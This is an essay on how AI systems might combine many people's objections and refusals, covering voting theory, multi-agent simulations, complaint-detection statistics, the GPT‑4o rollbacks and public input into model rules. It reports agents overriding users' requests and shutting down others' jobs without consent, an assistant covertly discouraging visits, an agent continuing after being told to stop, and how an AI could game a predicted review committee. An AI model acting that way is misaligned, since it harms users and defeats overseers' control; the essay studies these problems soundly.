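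Adding up how strongly people feel would protect the 49%, provided that everyone's feelings are on a common scale. One way to get such a scale is to adjust each person's scores so that they all vary by the same amount, much as Whitfill and Slocum did with the sums people would pay for better answers. Cederborg shows that when there are very many options, this gives enormous power to someone with a single obsession. Suppose there are a million options, and Bob wants exactly one of them and finds the rest equally worthless. After the adjustment, his option is worth 1,000 points more to him than any other. For someone whose scores are spread evenly, the best option is worth only about 3.5 points more than the worst. Bob can outvote almost 290 such people even if his option is the worst one for all of them. His advantage grows with the square root of the number of options, and a powerful AI would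 have far more than a million.

Bargaining has a different weakness, which is that people concede more to someone who wants to do more harm. Suppose delegates for 100 people negotiate over what the AI should do, knowing that if they fail to agree, it will choose one person at random and do what that person wants. This gives the majority a reason to compromise with the minority. But suppose one of the 100, Bill, thinks everyone else deserves to suffer, and would have the AI inflict 1,000 points of harm on each of them. A 1% chance of that is an expected harm of 10 points to each person, so each would give up as much as 10 points to satisfy him. If he wanted to inflict only 100 points of harm, they would each give up no more than one. Yudkowsky accepted this flaw in the bargaining version of CEV.

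An obvious fix is to allow only actions that make nobody worse off, but Cederborg argues that this rule would permit nothing, because in a group of billions every possible action, including doing nothing, makes somebody worse off. Whether that is true depends on what "worse off" is compared with. If it means worse off than if the AI did nothing, then doing nothing is always allowed, and the AI is merely useless. If it means worse off than if nobody had built the AI, even doing nothing may be forbidden. Either way, the rule gives everyone a veto, and such a veto already blocked most harmless actions in a building of 100 people.

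### Reasons to exaggerate

The rules so far take people's preferences as given, but once an AI weighs one person's preferences against another's, people have a reason to misreport them. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that tries to maximise the total benefit to the several people it serves. A robot serving one person has the same goal as she does, so she gains nothing by misleading it. With several people, each cares about their own benefit rather than the total.

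Suppose a home assistant sets the heating to the average of what two housemates ask for. Alice wants 18 degrees and Bob wants 22, so if both are honest it chooses 20. If Alice asks for 14 instead, the average is 18, which is what she wants. Bob can respond by asking for 26, and soon it is hard to tell from their requests how warm either of them likes to be. People can exaggerate their refusals in the same way. A resident who mildly dislikes a plan may object as if it were a disaster, because a mild objection would not be enough to stop it.

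In its basic form, a theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard states that any rule for making a group decision with at least three possible outcomes will sometimes reward people for acting strategically, unless one person decides everything. A simple vote on whether to stop avoids this problem because it has only two outcomes and nobody gains by voting against their own side. But if the AI also uses the objections to learn what to do next, there are more possible outcomes and the theorem applies.

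Fickinger and colleagues' solution is to learn from actions that have consequences for the people who take them. Suppose Alice and Bob each control the heating in their own bedroom for a trial period, and the assistant then uses the average of their settings for the shared rooms. To mislead it, Alice has to sleep at 14 degrees. If her discomfort is proportional to the temperature's distance from 18 degrees, each degree of exaggeration adds one degree of discomfort during the trial and spares her half a degree afterwards. She will be honest if the trial matters more than half as much to her as the period that follows.

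Fickinger and colleagues prove that when the direct consequences of a person's own choice matter enough to them, choosing honestly is their best strategy under any rule. Smaller consequences also reduce the incentive to vote strategically. In a vote with three people and three options, where the most popular option wins, one third of possible preferences give someone a reason to vote strategically if votes have no direct consequences. The share falls to one ninth when the consequences of a person's own choice matter as much to them as the robot's later action.

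Even honest demonstrations can leave out information the robot needs. Suppose one person values three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. Each will demonstrate their favourite, but the middle option, which neither would choose, has the highest total value, at 0.8. An earlier paper by Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), also titled *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, proves that a robot that watches one perfectly rational person and then copies her loses nothing, but a robot that does the same with several people can keep choosing badly forever.

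Fickinger and colleagues use Microsoft's chatbot Tay as their real example. In 2016 a group of users took less than 24 hours to teach it to make racist comments. The researchers suggest that this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where such messages would have had consequences for the sender. That is probably true, but work accounts would also have discouraged sincere people with unpopular views. In the bedroom example, only a dishonest person is worse off, whereas someone who complains about her employer's AI risks losing her job for being honest.

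Some rules give nobody a reason to lie, even when people can report anything without penalty. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) examine two such rules in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, assuming that each person's preferences are a weighted sum of known features. Under a random dictatorship, the AI picks one participant at random and follows their preferences, so each participant does best by stating them truthfully. Under issue-by-issue voting, people vote separately on each choice the AI may face. The rule counts only which side each person is on, so they gain nothing by exaggerating how strongly they feel. Neither rule protects the three residents well, because they have a 3% chance of being picked under the random dictatorship and lose every vote if the issues are decided by majority.

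Wojtowicz and colleagues also show how to maximise total benefit while limiting how much any individual or group may lose. If an action would benefit 97 residents by one point each and harm three others by 20 points each, the net gain is 37 points, so both a majority vote and a simple sum would approve it. A limit of 10 points on any individual's loss would block it. This protects the three residents without giving everyone a veto over trivial matters. But it relies on people to report their own losses, so anyone who wants to block an action has an incentive to claim a loss above the limit.

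### Refusal as a right

Under a limit on individual losses, some refusals are more than evidence to be counted. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon built a theory of morality on a similar idea. He argues that an act is wrong if every set of principles that allowed it could be reasonably rejected by someone. In his best-known example, Jones is trapped under equipment at a television station, receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuing him at once would interrupt a World Cup match for millions of viewers. Scanlon holds that we should rescue him now, because no single viewer has a complaint as serious as his, and the viewers' complaints cannot be added together to outweigh it.

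This gives each person something like a veto, but only reasonable objections count, which prevents the deadlock in the building where anyone can block anything. A resident who objects by mistake or over something trivial has not reasonably rejected the plan, while the three who would lose their belongings probably have. Somebody still has to judge which objections are reasonable, and an AI that used its own standards to do so would again be deciding which refusals to respect.

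Comparing complaints one at a time works badly for harms that are small for each person but large in total. In the example of the ten million homes, an engineer who would have to work several weekends to undo the update might have a stronger complaint than any single user who loses an occasional visit, even though the users together lose millions of visits. Scanlon's defenders could reply that the users' complaint is about being steered without their knowledge, which is serious even when they lose little. That seems right, but the reply would not apply to an accidental harm of the same size.

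Rights can also conflict with what everyone wants. In 1970 Amartya Sen described two men, Prude and Lewd, and a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. If each man decides about his own reading, Prude refuses the book and Lewd reads it, although both would prefer that Prude read it instead. Sen proved that no rule can always both give people even this much control over their own affairs and respect their unanimous preferences.

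The conflict arises because both men have preferences about what the other reads. An AI could avoid it by ignoring such preferences, as it would have to do to leave Dave alone. Sen suggested that people might have preferences about others' lives without wanting them to count. A developer who lets people say no in their own affairs will sometimes get a result that everyone likes less than some alternative. Most people would probably accept that when only a book is at stake.

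Cederborg demands that each person have a real influence over the AI's preferences about her. This is a stronger protection than the power to say "stop", because it applies when the AI acquires its goals and not only when it acts on them, but he does not consider it sufficient for safety. One difficulty is deciding which preferences are about whom. The owner's letters concern both her and the visitor who wrote them, and the two may want opposite things.

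### A separate agent for each person

Another way to avoid choosing a rule is to give everyone their own AI agent and let the agents work things out. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested this in 77 simulated scenarios in which people with different goals shared something scarce, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. They compared teams of agents, each serving one user, with a single agent that served everyone. The separate agents could send one another messages. With Claude Opus 5 as the agent, the results in three of the four settings were:

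| Setting | Measure | Separate agents | One shared agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Share of the best possible value | 30% | 64% |
| Code to merge before a deadline | Share of the best possible value | 81% | 92% |
| Urgent clinic appointments | Patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 70.5% | 84.3% |

In the remaining setting, which is the closest to a refusal, a group placed a joint food order or booked a trip, and one member made a specific request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. The shared agent honoured the request about twice as often as the separate agents. In 65–77% of team runs, depending on the model, at least one agent made a change that went against the request, for example adding a dish the person had declined.

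In the computing task, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Agents built on GPT and Qwen models shut down or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Runs in which this happened usually had higher total scores than other runs of the same scenario, so an evaluator who looked only at the total would have favoured agents that overrode other people.

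The shared agent succeeded, but it still needs an aggregation rule. In the computing and code-merging tasks, the researchers assigned a value to each job, so they had already decided what counted as good for the group. The users were also simulated and could not complain about how the agent balanced their interests. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that most existing systems are designed to satisfy one dominant user, so a shared agent might serve whoever gives it the most forceful instructions.

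Separate agents can also do much better than they did by default. In the clinic, clearer instructions about booking urgent patients raised the Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, well above the shared agent. In the group orders, the main problem seems to have been that agents acted before reading their messages. In at least 94% of completed team runs, someone had sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had it in view in only 47–67% of runs. Paliskara and colleagues reran the failed orders with a check that stopped an agent from paying until it had read everything the other agents sent. With Opus 5, the agents honoured the request in 73% of these reruns, compared with 46% of reruns without the check.

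## How fast a population can notice a harm and object

A good rule for combining refusals is of little use if the refusals come after the harm is done. Delay was the last premise in the case against populations, and the strength of that premise depends on what causes the delay.

### From harm to remedy

Six things have to happen before an objection ends a harm. The table compares the owner of the letters with the users in the ten million homes, where the assistant discourages visits to friends.

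| Stage | One owner and her letters | Ten million homes |
|---|---|---|
| The harm appears | The assistant carries off the box | Each user starts to lose about one visit every eleven weeks |
| Someone notices | She sees the box | Nobody can tell from their own visits |
| Someone reports it | She shouts | A user would have to contact the developer |
| Somebody combines the reports | Not needed | Staff or software have to connect complaints from different homes |
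| Someone with authority decides | Her shout is the decision | Managers decide whether to withdraw the update |
| The change takes effect | The assistant puts the box down | The developer restores the old version in every home |

When the owner shouts, she both reports the harm and decides that it should stop, because she has authority over her own letters. Her objection doesn't have to be combined with anyone else's. But she still has to notice the harm, and the assistant still has to obey. When Summer Yue told her email agent to stop, most of the damage happened after she gave the order and before it took effect.

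### How many complaints are enough

Combining reports can reveal a harm very quickly. Suppose 1% of an assistant's interactions normally give the user cause to complain, and a faulty update raises this to 2%. The developer wants to tell the two rates apart with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 5% chance of missing the fault. They can use a sequential test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed for such problems in the 1940s, to check the evidence after every interaction and stop as soon as it is strong enough.

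The test tracks a ratio: the probability of the record so far if the complaint rate is 2%, divided by its probability if the rate is 1%. The ratio starts at 1. A complaint is twice as likely at the 2% rate, so each complaint doubles the ratio. An interaction without a complaint is slightly less likely at that rate (98% against 99%), so each one lowers the ratio by about 1%. The developer concludes that the rate has doubled if the ratio reaches 19 (95% divided by 5%), and that it has not if the ratio falls to 1/19. For example, 14 complaints in 680 interactions bring the ratio to 2¹⁴ × (0.98/0.99)⁶⁶⁶, or about 19.

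If the rate has doubled, the test needs about 680 interactions on average. But suppose users report only one complaint in a thousand, which is a cautious assumption, since 1–3% of users volunteer a thumbs up or down. The developer then has to distinguish one report per 100,000 interactions from two, which takes about 690,000 interactions. The test still stops after about 14 reports, but collecting them takes about a thousand times as many interactions.

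If each of the ten million homes has one interaction a day, the waiting times are:

| Interactions that give cause to complain | Complaints that users report | Interactions needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise from 1% to 2% | All | 680 | 6 seconds |
| Rise from 1% to 2% | 1 in 1,000 | 690,000 | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| Rise from 1 to 2 per million | All | 6.9 million | 16 hours |
| Rise from 1 to 2 per million | 1 in 1,000 | 6.9 billion | Almost 2 years |

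When a widely used system has a common fault, collecting enough reports to detect it takes less than two hours even if hardly anyone reports it, so most of the delay must come from other steps. For a rare harm that few people report, collecting enough reports can be the slowest step.

Poor reporting also increases the harm more than the delay. With full reporting of the common fault, about 14 interactions have gone badly by the time the test stops, and half of them would have gone badly without the update. With one complaint in a thousand reported, about 14,000 have gone badly, 7,000 of them because of the update. If managers then take three days to withdraw the update, it causes another 300,000.

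The calculation works only if people stay equally ready to report problems. If a newspaper story prompts users to report two complaints in a thousand instead of one, the test will find a fault in an update that changed nothing. Users must also know they have something to complain about. In the ten million homes, they don't know, so complaints would stay at their usual level and the test would find no fault in the update.

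### Turning reports into evidence

Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, propose permanent channels for collecting such complaints. People report specific experiences with one AI system, an administrator pools the reports over time, and certain patterns lead to action, such as restoring an earlier version. The administrator could be the developer, a customer such as a hospital, or an outside body. A developer can act fastest but may ignore the findings or keep them private, while an outside body has to apply pressure through the press or the courts. Dai, Raji and colleagues knew of no such public channel in mainstream use for AI.

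Dai, Raji and colleagues compare two American databases to explain why pooling reports matters. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint about a bank to that bank, which has to reply, so people get answers. But the researchers found no sign that the database as a whole had led to enforcement or new laws, although academics have found worrying trends in it. The Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System, by contrast, is meant to reveal side effects that people report unusually often, and it has led to the discovery of several.

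*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper, presents a way to use reports to test whether a system harms some groups more than others. The test compares a group's share of the reports with its share of the users. Suppose people who live alone are 20% of an assistant's users but send 35% of the reports, or 1.75 times their share of users. They may suffer more harm, or they may only be more likely to report it. If they send at most 1.25 times as many reports per harm as the average user, their risk of harm is at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4 times the average.

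A newspaper story that doubled everybody's reporting would not change this test's result, because each group's share would stay the same. For the same reason, the test would not detect a harm that falls equally on every group, such as all kinds of user losing one visit in ten.

Dai, Gradu and colleagues tried the method on reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID‑19 vaccination. Doctors first suspected a link from individual cases, and later studies confirmed that young men were most at risk, a pattern no patient could have discovered from his own illness. Applied to the reports in the order they arrived, the test would have flagged men aged 18–29 after between 34 and 111 reports, or between 22 February and 20 April 2021, depending on the version and the threshold. However, the researchers knew in hindsight which side effect to look for.

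They also simulated complaints from 183,000 people turned down by three large American mortgage lenders, to test the effect of uneven reporting. One version of the test needed 638 reports on average when the threshold for over-representation was 1.2, and about 16,000 when it was 1.8. When the applicants with the weakest finances were the most likely to complain, the test raised alarms sooner but generally flagged groups with less cause for complaint. In one set of runs, the first groups flagged had an average risk only 5% above normal.

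### Two fast reactions to GPT‑4o

In the GPT‑4o flattery episode of April 2025, the whole sequence took five days. OpenAI published most of the dates, and The Decoder (2025) reported the last step:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts to release the update |
| Friday 25 April | The release is complete |
| 25–27 April | Users post examples of flattery, and OpenAI monitors early use and feedback |
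| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI recognises the problem, and late that night changes the model's standing instructions to reduce it |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts to restore the earlier version |
| Tuesday 29 April | Free users have the earlier version, and paying users are due to get it later that day |

After the full release, it took about two days to notice the problem, report it and combine the reports, less than a day to decide what to do, and about another day to restore the old version. But the earliest warning came from expert testers before the release, and OpenAI overruled their doubts and went ahead.

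OpenAI had no formal system for combining users' complaints. Dai, Raji and colleagues suggest that likes and reposts on X combined them instead, by pushing the same complaint to the top of many people's feeds. Complaints about flattery were well suited to spreading this way because the flattery affected almost everyone and made funny screenshots.

At about the same time, people on Reddit were describing relatives and partners with severe delusions that ChatGPT seemed to have encouraged. Some cases had gone on for weeks, so the April update could not explain all of them. Dai, Raji and colleagues think no rollback followed mainly because the problem was harder to fix, but also because Reddit threads read as individual stories and do less to show a pattern. Around the start of August, some three months after it had dealt with the flattery, OpenAI acknowledged in a post that GPT‑4o had sometimes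 failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency (quoted in Willison, 2025, *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*).

Later that month, users objected to losing GPT‑4o altogether:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | OpenAI releases GPT‑5 and removes GPT‑4o from ChatGPT with no transition period |
| 8 August | Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, says GPT‑4o will return for subscribers to the Plus plan |
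| 12 August | Altman says all paying users have it back, and promises "plenty of notice" before any future removal |
| 27 September | OpenAI confirms that it may switch sensitive conversations to another model, whichever one the user chose |
| 29 January 2026 | OpenAI announces that it will retire GPT‑4o |
| 13 February 2026 | OpenAI removes it from ChatGPT |

OpenAI made a concession to the first protest in about a day, partly because it could put GPT‑4o back on a menu and let each subscriber choose, without having to find out what most users wanted. In April, by contrast, it had to pick one version for everybody.

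The second protest was bigger but failed, which shows that a population can object in plenty of time and still lose if someone else makes the decision. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected posts with the hashtag #keep4o from August 2025 to March 2026 and found that activity peaked around GPT‑4o's final removal. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) described users in open revolt three days beforehand, partly because they found the newer model cold. Users had two weeks' notice and an organised campaign, so they had no trouble noticing the harm, reporting it and combining their complaints. But OpenAI (2026) had decided that its newer models met the earlier complaints and that too few people still used GPT‑4o.

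### Who spoke

The people who objected were a tiny and very active minority of ChatGPT's roughly 700 million weekly users. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English posts with the #keep4o hashtag from 6–14 August 2025. They came from 381 accounts, ten of which wrote 28% of the posts. Lai also reports that thousands of users protested within hours of the removal, so the sample covers only some of them. Nearly half of the replies in the sample addressed Altman or OpenAI directly, which probably helped the complaints reach someone who could act on them.

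Wu's larger collection has 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts in 38 languages, or about ten posts per account. That is only one account for every 110,000 weekly users. Both collections leave out anyone who objected without using the hashtag, and people who preferred GPT‑5 had little reason to use it. Lai warns that the posts may not reflect the views of users who said nothing.

OpenAI measured support differently, by the share of users who still chose GPT‑4o each day, which it put at only 0.1% by January 2026. With 700 million users, that would be 700,000 people, more than a hundred for every account in Wu's collection. The percentage probably understates how many would have chosen it, because OpenAI had restored the model only for paying customers. VentureBeat lists the plans that got it back, the cheapest of which cost $20 a month. If the 0.1% is a share of all users, most of those users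 had no way to choose GPT‑4o.

An unrepresentative protest can still be justified. The people who lose most have the most reason to speak, as did the three residents whose belongings the building's assistant was about to throw out. A random sample of users would consist mainly of people who had lost nothing. Among posts that gave a reason for objecting, Wu found that 37% mentioned trust, emotional support or an ongoing relationship with the model, 29% users' rights, and 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement. Fast protests like this one are good evidence that some people feel harmed, but they don't reliably show how many agree.

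User protests can also pull a developer in opposite directions. In April users complained that GPT‑4o had become too agreeable, and in August others complained that its replacement lacked warmth. Someone could consistently want a model that is warm but doesn't flatter, though the two protests probably came from somewhat different people. After the first protest, OpenAI conceded that no single default could suit 500 million weekly users.

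Some of the people worst affected may never join a protest, because they have come to believe a chatbot's delusions and see nothing to complain about. In the Reddit threads, someone close to them often raised the alarm. Dai, Raji and colleagues therefore suggest that a reporting channel could accept reports from users' friends and families.

### Waiting for agreement

On Community Notes, a feature of X, volunteers write notes that correct misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. This process is slower because X displays a note only if raters who usually disagree find it helpful. X publishes the data, so researchers can measure how long each stage takes.

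*Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) reports that the first helpful note on a post arrives after a median of 15.3 hours. The mean is 65.7 hours, because some notes take many days. For notes about health, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) reports that someone writes the first note a median of 10.4 hours after the post, and raters take another 7.2 hours to reach a verdict. Noticing and reporting a problem therefore take somewhat longer than combining the raters' judgements. Late notes take longer to win approval and win it less often, perhaps because raters have moved on.

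Most notes never reach readers. In the health sample, 87.9% did not collect enough ratings for a verdict, and *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) similarly reports that only 11% of notes in general are ever shown. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) reviews research finding that 91% of posts with at least one proposed note never display any, and that notes have typically appeared after about 80% of a post's engagement, too late for most of its readers.

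Individuals can object to a harm faster than a population can. *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* (2025) describes how users often correct a misleading post in the replies before any note exists. Replies need no approval, which makes them fast but also makes it harder for readers to know whether to believe them. The notes that X displays seem reliable. In one study that *Needs More Ratings* cites, medical professionals judged 98% of notes about COVID‑19 vaccines to be accurate. The rating process is probably part of the reason, and careful note writers may be too.

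Since July 2025, X has also let AI programs write notes. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) reports that they helped increase the number of notes shown by 86%, mostly on posts for which no human had proposed one. In February 2026, according to *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026), X added a system in which its model Grok drafts a note and contributors improve it. AI can therefore shorten the time needed to notice a misleading post and write a correction. But volunteers still rate every note, so extra notes add to their work, and opposing camps must still agree on a note.

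The #keep4o protest and Community Notes are at opposite ends of a trade-off between responding quickly and first finding out how many people agree. After about a day of protest, OpenAI promised to restore GPT‑4o without waiting to learn how many users agreed, and said it would watch usage to decide how long to keep it. Community Notes requires agreement, which usually isn't reached while the post is still spreading.

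### Harms too small or too sudden for one person

Data from many users can reveal a harm too small for one person to notice. Suppose users normally see friends three, four or five times a month, with each number equally likely, and an update to the assistant reduces the average from 4 to 3.6. A user who wrote down every visit would need about 45 months of records to tell the difference with a 5% chance of error either way. The developer needs the same amount of data but can get it from 45 users in one month. Bad weather might keep everyone at home that month, so a safer comparison would use about 90 users with the update and 90 without it.

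This would require recording people's social lives, which many users would refuse. A fall in visits is also not itself an objection, because some users may prefer a quieter life. But the developer could use the pooled data to tell users what the assistant had been doing, which they couldn't have noticed individually, and let each of them decide whether it should continue.

Irreversible harm is the strongest case against relying on a population's reaction. Even the fastest version of the vaccine test needed 34 reports, each about someone who was already ill. Releasing an update in stages limits how many people are harmed before the problem is detected. If the home assistant's developer tried the update in 1% of homes for a month, users would lose 40,000 visits instead of four million, and the trial would still supply far more data than the test requires. OpenAI's trial of GPT‑4o showed that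 a staged release works only if the developer measures the right thing. If a harm strikes everyone at once, there is no first group to learn from, so people have to object before release.

One person's "stop" can also come too late to prevent irreversible harm. Suppose an assistant is clearing out digital photographs and deletes 50 a second. If the owner needs four seconds to see what is happening and speak, she loses 200 photographs. She has full authority, and her objection doesn't need to be combined with anyone else's, but the assistant acts faster than she can react. An assistant that moved the photographs to a folder and emptied it after 30 days would give her a month to object.

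## Asking a population in advance, or predicting its answer

The users in the ten million homes cannot object in time to an assistant that keeps them from their friends, because they don't know that it does. But the developer could have asked them beforehand whether they would want such an assistant. If they had said no, its staff would still have to find out what the update was doing, but the developer could then withdraw it immediately, without waiting for complaints or holding a vote.

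### Public input into rules

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that tries out ways for the public to influence technology, asked about 1,000 Americans to choose rules for a chatbot. The two organisations used Constitutional AI, a training method in which the developer writes a list of principles (a "constitution") and an AI grader applies them to pick the better of two answers. At the time, Anthropic's chatbot Claude relied on a list that the company's employees had put together.

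Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, recruited 1,002 adults who matched the US population by age, gender, income and region. They accepted only people who had recently read about generative AI and talked about it with family or friends, because pilots without this filter had produced many off-topic statements. On Polis, a website for large discussions, participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's statements, and could add their own after 30 votes. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers kept 275 statements after removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and anything that a constitution could not change, such as "The AI should report illegal activity".

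To choose among these, the researchers used an aggregation rule that rewards agreement across opinion groups. Polis sorted the participants by their votes into two such groups, one with about two-thirds of them and the other with about a third. A statement's score was the share of the first group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the second. If 90% of each group agrees, the score is 81%. If 95% of the larger group and 60% of the smaller one agree, the score is only 57%, although 83% of all participants support the statement. The cut-off was about 72%, so the first statement would pass and the second would fail. Huang and colleagues based the cut-off on the length of the resulting list rather than on any view of how much agreement a rule needs. They wanted the public constitution to contain 95 distinct ideas, as many as Anthropic's own, because they knew that training worked with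 a list of that length.

*Collective Constitutional AI* presents the score as a protection against the tyranny of the majority, but *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. Both are partly right, because a minority can block a rule only if it is large enough to form its own opinion group. A rule that 97% of each group supports would score 94%, however badly it treats the other 3%. The three residents whose belongings the building's assistant was about to throw out would therefore lose again.

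Some failed statements had little support, such as "AI should be an ordained minister". Two others failed because the groups disagreed. One would have required the AI to put the common good before individual preferences or rights, and the other would have required it to put individual liberty before collective welfare. The public therefore did not settle the question that decides what happens to the three residents. The researchers also left the model to decide what to do when two of the chosen principles conflict.

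They then trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions. The model with the public's rules showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, and did equally well in mathematics and language. People who talked to both found little difference in how helpful or harmless they were. The public's model also declined to answer more political questions, so its answers matched Americans' opinions slightly less well, whichever political group the researchers compared it with. People may not want a chatbot to repeat their opinions, so this isn't necessarily a failure. But it means that a developer can't check whether a model follows the public's rules by comparing its answers with the public's opinions, and Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether it followed the rules.

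In *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked people about particular answers instead of rules. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 requests to a chatbot, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained their rankings. An AI model ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec, the document in which OpenAI sets out how its models should behave. On average, people agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. They disagreed most often about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

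OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes and adopted some of them. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), the company clarified its rule on political content for broad audiences but did not adopt proposals on tailored political content and erotica. OpenAI explained that participants had judged each request separately, without weighing effects such as large-scale targeted political persuasion. That is a fair point about the method, but the decision also shows that the company kept the final say. OpenAI adds that it is less likely to change rules that stand higher in the Spec's hierarchy. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Alignment Assemblies*, a review of its first nine months of such projects, concedes that "work still needs to be done to bind this input to outcomes".

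These exercises take months. OpenAI reported in February 2025 that it was running pilots with around 1,000 people. It published its results at the end of August, but the changes would not appear until the next version of the Spec. The Collective Intelligence Project's *We should all get to decide what to do about AI* gives a similar aim, "closer to months than years". This pace is much too slow for a harm already under way, but the delay doesn't matter if the rule exists before the harm begins.

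### What a guarantee would add

Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, point out that Collective Constitutional AI provides "no formal guarantees" and does not use established results from voting theory. They would treat the choice of a constitution as an election with many winners, in which the principles are the candidates. Voting theorists have designed rules for such elections that give each group influence in proportion to its size.

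If a fifth of the participants agreed on 15 principles that everyone else opposed, none of the 15 would be chosen under the scoring rule that Huang and colleagues used. A proportional rule that chose 75 principles, the number in the public constitution, would include about 15 of the group's. This would guarantee the group a share of the constitution, but proportionality works less well here than in a parliament, whose members can go on arguing. The chosen principles might contradict each other, and the model would have to apply them at once and settle any contradiction itself.

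Bachmann and colleagues also discuss a guarantee that nobody should be worse off for taking part. They suggest testing it by running an AI system with and without one person's stated preferences and counting how often she would have preferred the result without them. The test could reveal a system that uses what people tell it against them. For example, an assistant might learn from a user's complaints about loneliness on which evenings it can most easily keep her at home.

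### Judging a rule and facing a harm

People may approve a rule that sounds harmless and then object to what it does. Participants supported a principle in the public constitution that the AI should be as little scary as possible, and the resulting model refused a request for "a very scary story about death". Probably few of the people who voted for the principle wanted to stop others from hearing scary stories. Another principle favoured answers that show learning from mistakes. When asked whether it could learn new things, the model answered "Absolutely!" and said that it became smarter with more data, while the model with Anthropic's rules correctly said that it could not learn from its conversations. These are only two examples from a small model.

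The women in the Melbourne study of childbirth had the same difficulty with their own birth plans. If people can't reliably predict their own refusals, their votes on abstract rules for everybody are probably an even weaker guide.

One response is to have people judge cases, which would have revealed the trouble with ghost stories immediately. Researchers at the University of Washington held six workshops in 2023 with 20 legal experts, who discussed what made a chatbot's answer to a request for legal advice appropriate. The researchers used the experts' reasons to expand a few starting cases into a larger collection.

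People judging single cases can miss harms that appear only across many exchanges, which OpenAI gave as a reason for overruling its participants. One political message to one voter can look harmless, and so can one remark about the rain. Someone judging one evening's conversation with the home assistant would see nothing to reject, but someone voting on the rule "an assistant must not discourage people from seeing their friends" would very probably support it. Rules therefore seem better suited to harms that build up slowly, and cases to harms that are visible in one exchange. A developer could use both by drafting a rule, showing people a range of cases it would decide, and letting them change their votes. OpenAI did not take its final proposals back to the participants, and lists this among the study's limitations.

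### Predicting what people would say

If asking takes months, an AI might instead predict the answer. In an online discussion, a commenter argued that a committee of humans reviewing an AI's proposal is a physical system, which a sufficiently capable AI could predict like any other. Before an important decision, the AI would predict what the committee would say and treat that as feedback. If the prediction were accurate, the committee wouldn't need to meet. The commenter added that a real committee is easier to manipulate than a predicted one.

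The commenter was replying to Sophie Bridgers and colleagues, who had argued that people will have to keep confirming that AI systems act in line with human values. Bridgers answered for the group that people would have to keep checking whether the predictions were accurate, because values change and an AI might behave differently once it was in use. The group accepted that people could be involved less often if the checks went well.

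The two sides are closer than they sound, since a check needn't cover every decision. Suppose an AI predicts 1,000 committee verdicts, and real committees meet to decide 59 of those cases, chosen at random. If all 59 predictions are right, the developer can be 95% confident that the AI is wrong less than 5% of the time. To be equally confident of an error rate below 1%, it would need to sample 299 cases and find every prediction right. But the developer would learn little about cases unlike the ones it sampled, such as unprecedented events, and those are when people would most want a real meeting.

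The commenter's claim about manipulation is doubtful, because an AI that can predict a committee can try different wordings on the predicted committee until one succeeds. A real committee would at least notice that it was hearing the same proposal again. If each wording of a bad proposal has an independent 1% chance of winning approval, an AI that tries 300 wordings on the predicted committee has about a 95% chance of finding one that works.

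Even a perfect prediction of someone's answer is only evidence of what they value. If the assistant knew for certain that the owner would agree to throw out her letters, it would still not have her permission. Similarly, a population has not made a decision just because an AI has correctly predicted what it would decide. People could authorise an AI to act on its predictions, as they authorise a lawyer to settle a claim, but they would have to actually give that authorisation. The AI could not just predict that they would.

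OpenAI's project made a limited attempt to predict participants' views instead of asking them. A researcher proposed changes to the Model Spec, and an AI model judged whether the reasons participants had already written supported or contradicted each one. In a fully automated version, an AI also drafted the proposals. The researcher inferred from one conversation that people would want a chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated version did not identify. OpenAI acknowledges that the only way to establish what participants thought of a proposed change would be to go back and ask them.

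### How accurate the predictions are

Language models tested as stand-ins for survey respondents predict groups considerably better than individuals. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, gave two models the background of 685 people in each of 30 European countries and had the models answer 42 survey questions. When the models were given only a person's age, year of birth and gender, their country averages had no relation to the real ones (a typical correlation of −0.03). Adding the person's country raised the correlation to 0.52. Adding further personal details, such as education, income and politics, did not consistently improve the results.

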